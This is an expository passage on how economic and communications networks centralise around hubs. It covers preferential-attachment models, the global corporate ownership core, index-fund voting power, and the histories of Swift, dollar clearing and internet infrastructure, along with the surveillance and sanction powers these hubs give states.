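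Two competing firms can look evenly matched for a similarly long time. Oliveira showed in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that for an exponent p above 1, the chance that the eventual loser still has a substantial share after n customers falls only as n^(1−p). At p = 1.1, the market must grow about a thousandfold to halve this chance. A clear leader rarely loses its position, though, and a firm with 52 per cent of a large market will almost certainly never fall to 51 per cent.

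So the presence of three large suppliers today doesn't show that there will always be three, or that a monopoly is coming, since an exponent slightly below 1 can produce much the same picture. Krapivsky and colleagues found it hard to distinguish exponents between 0.8 and 1 by looking at how many links nodes have. In their citation data, the most cited of 783,339 papers had 8,904 citations, which was consistent with both an exponent of 0.86 and a linear model with adjusted details.

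The slowness also makes some predictions of a single winner irrelevant. No market has 10¹⁷ customers, and new technology or a new law would probably change the exponent long before a network grew to that size. A forecast needs both the exponent and the time the process would take. At γ = 3, a few dozen newcomers may be enough to determine the winner.

Measuring where new links go is better than inferring the exponent from a snapshot. Jeong, Néda and Barabási did this for four networks in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*. They found that a node's pull on new links grew linearly with its number of links in two of the networks and more slowly in the others. *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) summarises earlier measurements of this kind, which found exponents between 0.8 and 1.0 in several networks and, among scientific collaborators, a pull that grew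 linearly up to about 500 links and more slowly after that. This is some evidence against a general tendency towards one hub. But it is weak evidence about payments or cloud computing, where users, unlike scientific collaborators, pay fees to the hub and can lose their data when they leave. The change at about 500 links also shows that an exponent measured among small nodes may not apply to large ones.

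### What stops the hub

A limit on centralisation can either lower the exponent, so that size attracts newcomers less, or cap the hub's size however strong the attraction is. The test for both is whether the hub's share of new customers is larger than its share of existing ones, because the hub's share rises only while this is true.

Interoperability, which lets customers of competing networks reach each other, lowers the exponent. Suppose two networks have 90 and 10 customers and the exponent is 2. The larger network gets 90²/(90² + 10²), or 99 per cent, of new customers. Now suppose a contact on the other network is worth half as much as one on the customer's own. The networks are then worth 95 and 55, and the larger gets only 75 per cent of new customers. Its share falls because it already has 90 per cent of existing customers. If contacts on both networks are worth the same, new customers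 split evenly.

More generally, if a contact on the other network is worth a fraction w of one on the customer's own, the effective exponent for two networks of similar size is γ(1 − w)/(1 + w). An exponent of 2 falls below 1 once w is more than a third, so even partial interoperability may be enough to prevent a single hub. Interoperability doesn't affect economies of scale, though, so the larger network may still be cheaper to run.

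The hub's own pricing can have the same effect. If its pull grows as k^1.5 but its price increases reduce that pull by a factor of k^0.7, the net exponent is 0.8. This limit is unreliable because the hub controls its prices. It can keep them low until its rivals have left the market, then raise them to just below the level at which a new rival could survive.

Multi-homing mainly changes the number of hubs. In Krapivsky and Krioukov's model, newcomers who each make m links to different nodes eventually produce m hubs, each linked to nearly everyone. With m = 2, each hub has as many customers as a single hub would have had, but only about half of the links. If sales are divided in the same way, the HHI is 5,000 instead of 10,000. Customers can also move business from one hub to the other without a new contract, so each is easier to avoid than a single hub would be. Multi-homing can also lower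 the exponent if customers lose little by adding a second provider. A shop that already accepts the most popular payment card loses little by also accepting a small one, so the small card doesn't have to match the large one's reach.

Deliberate second-sourcing, or giving some business to a supplier other than the largest, limits the largest supplier's share. If every customer spends at least 30 per cent of its budget elsewhere, no supplier can have more than 70 per cent of sales, whatever the exponent. If they all choose the same second supplier, the market ends up with two hubs. Buyers tend to second-source too little, because each pays the whole extra cost of its own second supplier, while all of them benefit if a competitor survives.

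A more radical approach is to avoid the most popular option altogether. In Krapivsky and Redner (2013), *Choice-Driven Phase Transition in Complex Networks*, each newcomer shortlists two nodes and links to one of them. A node's chance of being shortlisted is proportional to the number of links it already has. In a simulated network of 10,000 nodes, the largest hub had 3,399 links when newcomers chose the more popular of the two, and 8 when they chose the less popular. With a shortlist of three, always choosing the most popular produces a single hub linked to about 76 per cent of all nodes, however large the network grows. A proportional advantage in shortlisting (an exponent of 1) therefore doesn't protect a market from a dominant hub if buyers then pick the best-known name on the list.

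Varied needs also limit the hub's share, but the limit can be high. If 20 per cent of customers choose according to their needs and split evenly between two suppliers, neither supplier can exceed 90 per cent. With an exponent of 3 among the other customers, one supplier will get very close to 90 per cent. The outcome also depends on whether additional users keep adding value. In the example of products A and B, the buyers' preferences only delayed lock-in, but both products would survive if the advantage of having more users stopped growing before it outweighed those preferences.

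Congestion limits how many customers a hub can serve well, so its effect on the hub's share depends on the size of the market. A supplier with room for a million customers could serve 91 per cent of a market of 1.1 million but only 10 per cent of a market of 10 million. In the network-formation models, a limit on the number of links had a similar effect and produced several connected hubs. A company can often build more capacity, so congestion is a lasting limit only where something the hub needs is slow or impossible to expand.

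## How can we tell whether a concentration was unplanned?

The network models prove that hubs can form without a plan. Whether a particular hub did so is a question about its history.

### What an invisible-hand explanation has to show

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out the standard account in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978), which deals with social patterns that seem to require a designer. As Curren recounts in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987), her explanations replace the designer with a mechanism that combines the separate actions of many people. They start before the pattern exists, with individuals who have ordinary beliefs and aims, and proceed in stages until the pattern is complete. The individuals act rationally without foreseeing or intending the result, and each stage has to sound like part of the "ordinary and normal course of events".

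Her most detailed example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Seventy people, 35 white and 35 black, live in a row of houses in random order. Each wants only to avoid being in a minority among the nine nearest houses, counting their own and four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied, and the residents have sorted themselves into six segregated clusters.

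*Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) gives a similar definition, in which a pattern arises or continues "through the interactions of agents having no such overall pattern in mind". Sometimes a filter removes whatever doesn't fit, as when high-cost suppliers go bankrupt. In other cases people adjust to their neighbours, as in Schelling's row. Nozick called the opposite a hidden-hand explanation, in which apparently unrelated events turn out to be somebody's design.

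A test that rules out any foresight is probably too strict. Curren points out that a trader might foresee the price of beets, and even try to push it there, without being able to affect it. In his view, an outcome is designed only if the same person or group foresees it, tries to bring it about and has the power to do so. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, distinguishes knowing about a result from acting for its sake. A doctor may know that a treatment will lead to a patient's death without intending to kill. Similarly, the process is still unplanned if a bank joins the largest clearing house for its lower fees, even if it knows that joining adds to concentration.

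This is harder to apply to a large firm, which may have all three of Curren's ingredients. Tieffenbach reports a similar complaint about Nozick's account of how a state could arise, in which the dominant protection firm comes close to aiming at that result.

### Six tests

An explanation can meet these definitions and still be false. The following tests combine the definitions with ordinary rules of evidence.

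1. The mechanism has to move the people who actually chose. If the explanation is that buyers wanted low prices, their contracts, records or answers to questions should show them comparing prices.
2. The mechanism has to be strong enough to produce the pattern. A network effect can be real and still too weak to create a dominant hub, as the models with an exponent below 1 showed.
3. Planning, law or force must not explain the pattern better. Mild preferences are enough to segregate Schelling's row, but in American cities landlords, lenders and officials also deliberately kept black families out of white districts. Law can work indirectly too. Nozick asks what to call a pattern that arises from incentives somebody set up to produce it, since its designers can see it and the people inside can't.
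4. The mechanism has to predict something that its rivals don't. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that some banks planned their central position and that they didn't. If a tightly connected core would appear with probability 0.9 without a plan and 0.8 with one, finding a core raises the chance that there was no plan only from 50 to 53 per cent.
5. The investigator has to count cases that stayed dispersed. If 40 out of 50 concentrated markets have strong network effects, these look like the cause. But if 80 out of 100 dispersed markets have them too, the proportion is the same in both groups.
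6. The outcome has to last, for reasons that the explanation covers. Curren objects that a history of how a pattern arose need not explain why it persists. In Schelling's row the same preferences do both, but Nozick sketches a ruling class that forms as rich families send their children to the same schools and recruit from the same circles, and that later maintains itself deliberately.

If the people choosing had other motives, or the mechanism is too weak to account for the concentration, the explanation is wrong or at best incomplete. If the explanation predicts nothing new, it may be right, but nobody can tell yet.

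A pattern can last without being good. In *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) distinguished explanations in which individual actions add up to a pattern from evolutionary ones, in which institutions survive because they work well. She argued that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand to argue against social planners confuse the two.

### A core of companies that own each other

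Corporate ownership is a useful case for trying out the tests, because researchers have both measured a concentration and built a model that produces one without a plan. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) provides the measurement. It identified 43,060 transnational corporations in Orbis 2007, a commercial database of companies and shareholders, then traced their owners upwards and their holdings downwards. The resulting network contained 600,508 firms and people, with about a million ownership links.

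Share registers record ownership, but control has to be estimated. Vitali and colleagues measured it by the revenue of the companies that a shareholder could influence, directly or through other companies:

control of i = Σ Cᵢⱼ × (revenue of j + control of j)

The sum runs over the companies j in which i holds shares, and Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of control over j that i's stake gives it. Suppose fund A owns 60 per cent of company B, which has revenue of $100 million, and B owns 60 per cent of company C, which has revenue of $50 million. Under a threshold rule, a majority owner has full control and everyone else has none, so A controls all $150 million. Under a linear rule, control equals the percentage owned, so A controls 0.6 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 50 = $78 million.

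A third rule compares each stake with the others in the same company. A shareholder with 10 per cent, alongside nine known holders with 1 per cent each, gets 10²/(10² + 9 × 1²), or about 92 per cent of control. When companies own each other in a loop, the basic formula counts the same revenue repeatedly, so Vitali and colleagues removed the links that led back to the company they were measuring.

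They found a core of 1,318 companies, each of which owned shares in every other directly or through a chain of holdings. Together, these companies owned about three quarters of the core. Three quarters of them were financial firms. Under the threshold rule, 737 shareholders had 80 per cent of the control over the revenue of all the transnational corporations. Of these shareholders, 147 were corporations in the core, and together they had nearly 40 per cent. The other two rules gave similar figures, with 122 to 151 corporations having 37 to 40 per cent.

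Even so, the result depends on how researchers define control. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) analysed holdings in 49 million companies in 2016, using a measure that allows for scattered votes adding up to control. Financial institutions appeared less powerful, and governments more powerful, than in earlier work. The two studies are also nine years apart and differ in coverage, so the measure may not explain the whole difference. Any explanation of why financial firms dominate has to consider that they may dominate less than the earlier study suggested.

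Neither result shows one actor at the centre. Barclays, first in the 2007 ranking, had about 4 per cent of total control. Vitali and colleagues called the top holders in the core an economic "super-entity", but wrote that no study had established whether it had ever acted as a bloc.

### A model with no plan

In *Spontaneous centralization of control in a network of company ownerships*, Krause, Peixoto and Bornholdt (2013) asked whether such a core could form without anyone aiming for it. Their model has a fixed number of companies that all follow the same rules, and each link means that one company owns part of another. The model repeats three steps.

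1. Control flows through shares. Company j has a control score vⱼ = 1 − α + α × Σ wᵢⱼvᵢ, where wᵢⱼ is the fraction of company i that j owns and α is the part of control that passes to owners. At α = ½, owning 75 per cent of a company with a score of 2 contributes ½ × 0.75 × 2 = 0.75 to the owner's score.
2. Control raises buying power. A company's owners divide its shares in proportion to their own scores, so two owners with scores of 3 and 1 get 75 and 25 per cent. An owner whose score rises therefore gets a larger part of everything it co-owns, which raises its score again.
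3. Companies trade links. The model randomly picks one shareholding to end and another to create. If the new stake brings its buyer at least as much control as the old one brought its seller, the trade goes ahead. Otherwise it goes ahead with probability e^(−β × shortfall), where β measures how well companies foresee the advantage of a trade. At β = 10, a shortfall of 0.3 leaves a 5 per cent chance.

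At β = 0, every trade goes ahead and the network stays random. With 30,000 companies, α = ½ and β = 10, a densely linked core of about 45 companies formed. This core made up 0.15 per cent of companies but had about 57 per cent of the control. It directly controlled only a third of the companies through its own shareholdings and reached the rest through intermediaries. Another 0.85 per cent of companies had 25 per cent of the control.

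The core's share of control depended on the size of the network. With 300,000 companies, the core was about 120 companies (0.04 per cent) and had 41 per cent of the control. The most powerful 1 per cent of companies had about 82 per cent in both networks. In the smaller network, the average member of the core had a little over 1 per cent of all control, so the feedback produced a core with dozens of members. Nothing in these results suggests that one of them would later absorb the others.

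### Could have, or did?

Krause and colleagues concluded that a centralised structure can emerge without being an explicit goal of the companies involved. This is enough to rebut the claim that such a core must be the work of a conspiracy. To show that the core of 2007 arose without a plan, the explanation would have to pass the six tests, and on present evidence it passes few of them clearly.

The buyers' motives are mostly assumed. Krause and colleagues assumed that control brings profit and buying power, but they also listed other reasons why companies buy shares, including dividends, speculation and shared knowledge, and called the actual mechanisms largely unknown. Companies in the model don't seek the core that results, but they do seek control over other companies, so even if the explanation is right, it still involves companies that wanted power.

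The mechanism can produce a core and roughly the right concentration, but it failed to reproduce the real distribution of holdings. In the data, the number of companies in which an owner has shares varies smoothly over a very wide range. In the model, owners either cluster around a typical number or split into two groups, with owners in one group holding shares in far more companies than those in the other. Krause and colleagues suggested that their model had reached equilibrium and the real economy hadn't. That may be right, but it leaves the actual process unmodelled. How control was centralised also depended on α and β, which they didn't measure in real companies. At α = 0.2, a small core had nearly all the influence, while at α = 0.8 control was spread through a hierarchy.

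Deliberate arrangements played some part in the real network. Vitali and colleagues note that companies set up cross-shareholdings to prevent takeovers, share information or weaken competition. Thousands of small plans like these could still add up to a core that nobody planned. But neither study compared the unplanned explanation with collusion. Vitali and colleagues also couldn't compare the network with a random one, because randomly swapping a 10 per cent stake in a small company for 10 per cent of a large one would give the owner a holding it couldn't afford.

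Collusion and feedback both predict a core, so finding one hardly distinguishes them, but the order of events might. If feedback is the cause, companies that gain control should afterwards buy more shares than equally rich companies that didn't gain it, whereas colluding companies should vote together. Data from a single year shows neither pattern. Krause and colleagues also suggest that rules against collusion could fail and that limits on indirect control would be more promising. Countries that adopt only one of these policies could provide some evidence.

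In an earlier study of 48 countries, Glattfelder and Battiston found that only a few national networks had the same overall structure, with a core between its owners and the companies it owns. If feedback between control and buying power operates everywhere, something else must explain why this structure is rare within countries. But the earlier study covered only listed companies and their direct shareholders, so it could have missed chains of ownership that connect a core.

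Several of the leading companies in the 2007 ranking soon lost their places. Merrill Lynch was tenth and Lehman Brothers thirty-fourth. Lehman went bankrupt in 2008, and Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America. Barclays sold its main fund-management business to BlackRock in 2009. BlackRock wasn't among the top 50 in 2007 and is now the world's largest asset manager. Concentration can persist while the leading companies change, but showing that it did would require repeated measurements made in the same way.

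### Shares that belong to someone else

Many of the largest holders in these rankings manage other people's money. A manager that holds 5 per cent of a company for a million savers passes the dividends on to those savers, who can withdraw their money at any time. It seems odd to say the manager has as much control as an owner who bought the stake to run the company.

*How the network properties of shareholders vary with investor type and country* traces the debate about the gap between ownership and control to Berle and Means, who argued in the 1930s that American shareholders lacked effective control of their companies. La Porta and colleagues later studied large companies in 27 wealthy economies and concluded that large shareholders typically do have power.

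The main reply to the objection is that control depends on votes, and the manager usually casts them. The manager therefore helps choose the board, even though the savers get the dividends. Managers can also have influence without voting against anyone. Vitali and colleagues cite work on private discussions in which investors use their support for a company's management to bargain.

A fund manager's voting power doesn't show how the manager votes. In the American research that Vitali and colleagues summarise, Fidelity's fund supported proposals that management opposed only 33 per cent of the time, while 11 others did so more than 60 per cent of the time on average. One proposed reason for siding with management was that fund companies also wanted to run the pension plans of the firms whose shares they held. Ranking managers by shareholdings would make two with equal stakes look equally powerful,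 even if one never opposed a board.

### How low fees gather votes

Index funds are a clearer case of votes gathering without a plan. An index fund holds all or most of the companies in a list such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies, in proportion to their market value. Two funds that track the same list earn almost the same return before fees, so a saver has good reason to pick the cheaper one. A 0.04 per cent fee on $100,000 is $40 a year, compared with $500 for a 0.5 per cent fee. Economies of scale let a large manager charge less, so it attracts more money, and the shares it buys with that money carry votes.

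Three American managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have gained the most from this. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* puts their combined holdings at roughly 20 per cent of the US stock market, while the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *say on pay 2025 proxy voting review of large asset managers* (2026) gives 15 to 16 per cent of the S&P 500. The Harvard review adds that they are the top shareholders in more than 75 per cent of those companies and that their holdings understate their voting influence. One reason is that many small shareholders don't vote. If only 80 per cent of shares are voted, a manager with 20 per cent of the shares has 25 per cent of the votes cast.

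Bebchuk and Hirst (2022) criticise the downplaying of this power and argue that it insulates corporate managers. Recent votes fit the second point. Semafor reports that in contests for board seats at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American index, Vanguard supported 8.6 per cent of dissident candidates, State Street 11 per cent and BlackRock 14 per cent. The forum's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) found that the ten largest American asset managers supported management more than the next 40 did.

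Support for existing boards can still decide elections. Suppose the three managers cast 25 per cent of the votes, and the other shareholders prefer a challenger by 60 to 40. Those shareholders give the challenger 45 per cent of all votes cast and the board 30. If all three managers support the board, it wins by 55 to 45. Each manager can reach that decision separately, without any agreement between them. But none of them can count on the other two, so their combined position is weaker than that of a single holder with 25 per cent.

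The unplanned explanation fits index funds better than it fit the core of 2007. Low fees are a plausible motive for savers and a sufficient one, since money that follows low fees will gather in the largest funds even if no saver thinks about voting. The unplanned explanation also predicts a different pattern of holdings from a planned one. A manager that set out to control particular companies would buy larger stakes in them, while an index fund's stakes follow the index, whatever the manager thinks of each company. The managers certainly wanted to grow, as Microsoft did, but they could do so without seeking votes. A proper comparison would still have to include countries where index funds are cheap and popular but votes have stayed dispersed.

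Law explains part of the pattern, though, because contracts and regulation determine who votes the shares that savers' choices bring together. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats a manager as having the authority to vote when a contract gives it broad discretion and doesn't mention voting. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule". Under a different default, the same fund choices could have left the votes scattered or unused.

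### Giving the votes back

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors choose a policy for voting their portion of its shares. Almazora reports that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier. Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 participating investors with $151 billion, up from 82,000 with $9 billion in 2025. The company plans to include all its American equity index funds in 2027.

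So far this has moved few votes. Vanguard's programme covered about $4 trillion in assets, and participants held less than 4 per cent of that. Where investors had chosen a policy, 28 per cent of the assets went to the fund's own policy, which leaves the decision with the manager, and 38 per cent went to voting with the company's board. At those rates, investors moved about 2.7 per cent of eligible assets away from the fund's policy, and more than half of that went to supporting boards.

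Low participation in voting-choice programmes is some evidence that savers didn't choose these funds for the votes, but it could also reflect inconvenience. In a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, 55 per cent expressed strong interest in such programmes. Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* quotes Alex Thaler, who runs a voting start-up, on how hard it is to get people even to open the email. Many savers also couldn't take part. A little over 26 per cent of BlackRock's $12.5 trillion in assets qualified for its programme when that article appeared in September 2025.

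Changing the default could matter more than voluntary participation. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued in December 2026, restates that managers who vote for clients must do so in the clients' best interest. Almazora reports that the guidance also lets managers and clients agree that the manager won't vote or will use mirror voting. A manager using mirror voting divides its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. If the three managers in the example had done this, the challenger would have won by 60 to 40.

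Neither approach necessarily disperses power. If the three managers cast 25 per cent of the votes and then abstain, or split their votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, a hedge fund that had 15 per cent of the votes cast now has an effective share of 20 per cent, because 15 is a fifth of the remaining 75. Unlike an index fund, the hedge fund may have bought its shares to influence the company.

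## How did finance and communications get their central nodes, and what power did these give?

There is little evidence of why the companies in the ownership core of 2007 bought shares in each other. The history of the main hubs in finance and communications is easier to judge, because many of the people who built them recorded their aims and fears.

### A shared network instead of a private one

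In the late 1960s, banks sent each other international payment instructions by telex, a network of machines that typed messages over telegraph and telephone lines. One payment abroad often took more than ten messages. Clerks wrote them in free text, other clerks interpreted them, and both banks worked out a security code by hand from printed tables. A consortium of six major banks began looking for a better system, and 68 banks in 11 countries were paying for two studies of a private network by 1971 (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012, *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009*).

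First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, helped pay for the studies but was also developing its own system, MARTI. It told the banks it dealt with that it would return their instructions unless they adopted MARTI's format by 31 March 1975. Farrell and Newman write that European banks and First National's American competitors worried about becoming dependent on MARTI. European banks already had reason to cooperate. *Banking Groups Redux* (Ross and Schenk, 2025) describes how they formed groups for cross-border business to protect their position at home as other banks entered their markets.

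On 3 May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded a cooperative, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or Swift. They put its headquarters near Brussels, which avoided a choice between New York and London. The banks owned it, elected its board and received shares according to how much they used it. Swift carries messages, such as payment instructions, but it holds no money and settles no payments.

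MARTI explains only part of this. The threat probably did more to make banks commit to the shared network than to give them the idea, since the studies were under way by 1971 and Swift was almost two years old when MARTI's deadline arrived. Swift's membership rose only from 239 to 270 banks by the end of 1975. Swift carried its first message in May 1977, and First National closed MARTI the same year.

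### How Swift became hard to avoid

A new network is of little use until others have joined, so Swift's designers made it compatible with telex. A bank could prepare a message once, and its software would send it by Swift or telex depending on what the receiving bank had, so early members could easily use both networks. Scott and Zachariadis report that some banks later adopted Swift's message formats for their internal systems too, which would have made leaving harder.

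| Year | Institutions | Countries and territories | Messages that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 518 | 22 | 3.4 million |
| 1987 | 2,360 | 64 | 222 million |
| 1997 | 6,176 | 164 | 812 million |
| 2007 | 8,332 | 208 | 3.5 billion |
| 2024 | over 11,500 | 224 | 13.4 billion |

Swift's *Our story* gives the membership for 1977, and Swift's annual letter to shareholders gives the figures for 2024. Between 2007 and 2024, the number of institutions rose by about 40 per cent while the number of messages almost quadrupled. Most of the growth in messages therefore came from existing members sending more.

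Swift's members voted in 1987 to admit brokers and exchanges, but kept fund managers out until 1992. Swift also rejected the French post office, La Poste, because it wasn't a traditional bank. In 1997, the European Commission found that Swift had a monopolistic position in international payment messages and had misused it. Swift agreed to open its network to more institutions, and Farrell and Newman point out that even more of them came to depend on it as a result.

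Swift's founders deliberately built a hub and joined it out of self-interest, but they didn't foresee how large it would become. They wanted fewer errors and lower costs in payments between members, and Scott and Zachariadis found that they weren't thinking about network effects at all.

### Why dollar payments go through American banks

Swift only carries messages, so the money has to move another way. Suppose a Brazilian importer owes a Korean supplier $1 million. Each firm's bank keeps a dollar account with a bank in the United States, called its correspondent. The Brazilian bank's correspondent deducts $1 million from that bank's account and transfers it to the Korean bank's correspondent, which adds it to the Korean bank's account. The transfer between the two correspondents usually goes through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, which large banks own. This process is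 called dollar clearing. Although neither firm is American, the payment depends on two banks that must obey American law.

Governments did more to create this hub than they did to create Swift. At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, 44 countries agreed on a system that would fix their currencies to the dollar. The United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. Central banks then needed dollars to defend their exchange rates.

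The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, and the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed by 1973, but the dollar stayed at the centre. In April 2025, it was on one side of 89 per cent of foreign-exchange trades, according to the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Traders use the dollar because other traders do. With 40 currencies, a separate market for every pair would mean 780 markets, but only 39 are needed if everyone trades through the dollar. Governments deliberately put the dollar at the centre, and it has stayed there in large part because traders find it in their own interest to use it.

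### How the internet acquired centres

The internet's designers wanted a network without a centre. A telephone call had to go through an exchange, but the internet splits data into packets that can take any open route. Farrell and Newman quote the activist John Gilmore, who said in 1993 that the net "interprets censorship as damage, and routes around it". Packets can still take different routes, but concentration developed in the cables that carry them and in the services that run over the network.

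Roughly 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic, according to figures that Farrell and Newman cite. In 2008, a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast, and many people across the Middle East and South Asia lost their internet connections. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used to rent most of their capacity from telephone companies but now pay for many new cables themselves. On land, networks meet at internet exchange points, where one connection lets a network reach many others. They do this for the same reason that the 200 banks each replaced 199 links with one.

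Companies also rent computers instead of running their own. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon's share of spending on cloud infrastructure at about 30 per cent in mid-2025, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. These shares contribute about 1,470 to the HHI, and the smaller suppliers add little. The market is about as concentrated as one divided equally among six or seven firms, and American merger authorities would call it moderately concentrated.

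Farrell and Newman give a much more dramatic estimate, that 70 per cent of global web traffic goes through Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia. But the headline of the article they cite is about all of Loudoun County, where many companies have data centres, so it is poor evidence of Amazon's share.

A content-delivery network stores copies of websites close to their readers and filters out attacks. Small websites can buy speed and protection from it that they couldn't afford to build themselves. Cloudflare, one of the largest of these companies, serves about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to permissions in one of its databases doubled the size of a file that its software used to detect bots. The software couldn't handle the larger file and crashed on machines around the world. X, ChatGPT and many other services had errors for about three hours. Packets could still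 reach Cloudflare, but there was no other route to the websites behind it.

Mark Nottingham, a longtime internet standards engineer, discussed this problem in RFC 9518 (2023), a commentary in the series where internet engineers also publish standards. It covers cases where one entity or a small group can "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function of the internet. Nottingham argues that technical standards can do little about many of these cases, because the causes are often economic.

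Email's open standards haven't prevented centralization. They let anyone run a mail server that can exchange messages with every other server, but filtering spam takes work, and large providers often distrust messages from small, unfamiliar servers, so most people use a large provider. Nottingham thinks standards can still help by making it easier to switch providers.

He also argues that some centralisation is useful. For example, domain names need a single agreed list at the top, or the same address could lead to two different websites. This list is the internet's most deliberately created hub. Farrell and Newman recount that the American government stopped a plan by Jon Postel, an early leader of the internet, to create a global institution for it. The government instead gave authority to ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California, under a contract that ended only in 2016.

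American law also unintentionally helped the large platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 had a fairly narrow purpose, but it protected companies from lawsuits over what their users posted, which let Facebook and YouTube grow without checking every post.

Most of the internet's hubs grew out of self-interest, with some unintended help from the law. China's platforms come closer to having been imposed, because the state kept out the large American companies and domestic ones took their place.

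### Watching traffic and denying access

Farrell and Newman start with asymmetric growth, the tendency of networks to grow around a few hubs for the reasons described earlier. They add that most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States, because these countries led in the relevant technologies when the networks were growing. Each hub is therefore subject to some government's laws, and that government can use the hub in two ways.

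The panopticon effect is the ability to see what passes through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard at the centre can watch all the inmates. A state that can demand a hub's records learns about dealings between foreigners without having to spy on each one.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked Swift for help in tracing illegal payments. Swift refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. Its former chief executive Lenny Schrank recalled that this was when "we first began to think the unthinkable", that governments might want Swift's data.

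After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury ordered Swift to hand over data. The Treasury could do this easily because Swift kept a second copy of its records in Virginia. The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in June 2006. Swift later arranged for messages within Europe to stay in European data centres, but in 2010 the European Union agreed to let the United States keep receiving data under safeguards. Farrell and Newman conclude that the leading European politicians quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the Americans shared what they found.

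The chokepoint effect is the ability to deny others access to a hub. In January 2012, an American campaign group asked Swift to expel Iranian banks. Within days, a Senate committee backed a bill that would have allowed sanctions against Swift. In March, the EU prohibited Swift from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and Swift disconnected them. Iranian institutions had sent and received about 2.3 million messages in 2010, at most one in every 1,800 on the network. Swift could easily do without this traffic, but the Iranian institutions had no comparable way to reach foreign banks.

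To do this, a state needs jurisdiction, meaning physical or legal authority over the hub. It also needs suitable domestic institutions, such as laws that let officials demand records and an agency able to enforce sanctions.

| State and network | Jurisdiction over hubs | Domestic institutions | Resulting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, finance | Strong, but shared with the EU over Swift | Subpoenas and a sanctions office | Surveillance and denial |
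| United States, internet | Strong | Surveillance laws, but few powers to order cut-offs | Mainly surveillance |
| EU, Swift | Strong | Fragmented, with sanctions needing unanimity | Denial when all members agree |

The United States was well placed to conduct surveillance on the internet. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), called it "a home game for us." Under a programme called PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. The NSA also collected data from internet exchange points, the places where undersea cables reach land and the telephone company AT&T.

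Farrell and Newman give two reasons why the United States didn't also use the internet to cut countries off. It had committed itself in the 1990s to leaving online business largely alone, so it had few legal means of ordering companies to exclude anyone. It also believed that an open internet served its interests. The two reasons lead to different forecasts, because a government that lacks the legal means needs new laws before it can act, while one that has chosen restraint can change its policy at any time.

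Later events suggest that the United States can also cut some companies and individuals off from internet services. In 2019, American export restrictions forced Google to stop supplying its apps for new phones from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it hadn't suspended services to the court. The claim that the United States has only surveillance power on the internet still fits countries, however, since ICANN refused when Ukraine asked it in 2022 to disable Russia's internet domains.

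### Why an unplanned hub can be more useful

The power to exclude often went unnoticed for years. The political scientist Drezner points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that the United States was at the centre of world capital markets long before it made much use of financial sanctions. Treasury officials resisted the first attempts because they expected the sanctions to backfire, and they were later surprised by the effects.

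Drezner suggests that this lack of foresight may even be necessary. People join a network more readily if nobody seems to have thought of using it against them, and the longer nobody does, the safer it looks. Firms and non-profit organisations also arouse less suspicion than governments. States have had less success with energy and transport networks, where their involvement was obvious from the start and may have put others off joining.

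If this is right, a hub that nobody planned as a weapon can give a state more power than one it built for that purpose. If a government had proposed Swift in 1973 as a way to exclude its enemies' banks, probably few banks outside its own alliance would have joined. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on few cases. Pipelines also differ from payment networks in other ways; for example, a new user doesn't make a pipeline much more valuable to existing users.

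### Do the gaps fill in?

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected power in these networks to spread out. Farrell and Newman report that they accepted that the United States looked like a hub at first, but thought it a mistake to picture a wheel with an American empire at the center. Keohane and Nye thought different networks could have different hubs. They also expected a central position to become less of an advantage as "structural holes" (missing links between two groups, which benefit whoever connects them) filled in.

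Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model gives a reason to expect what Keohane and Nye predict. An intermediary in the model earns nothing once there is a second route, so customers have a reason to look for one, and outsiders may offer it. But the centre survives in the model if links are expensive enough, so whether the prediction holds depends on what new routes cost compared with what the hub takes.

Nye added that states whose economies depend on each other are less likely to attack each other's networks, because the attacker would suffer too. This protects China better than it protects Iran, which accounted for only a small share of Swift's messages.

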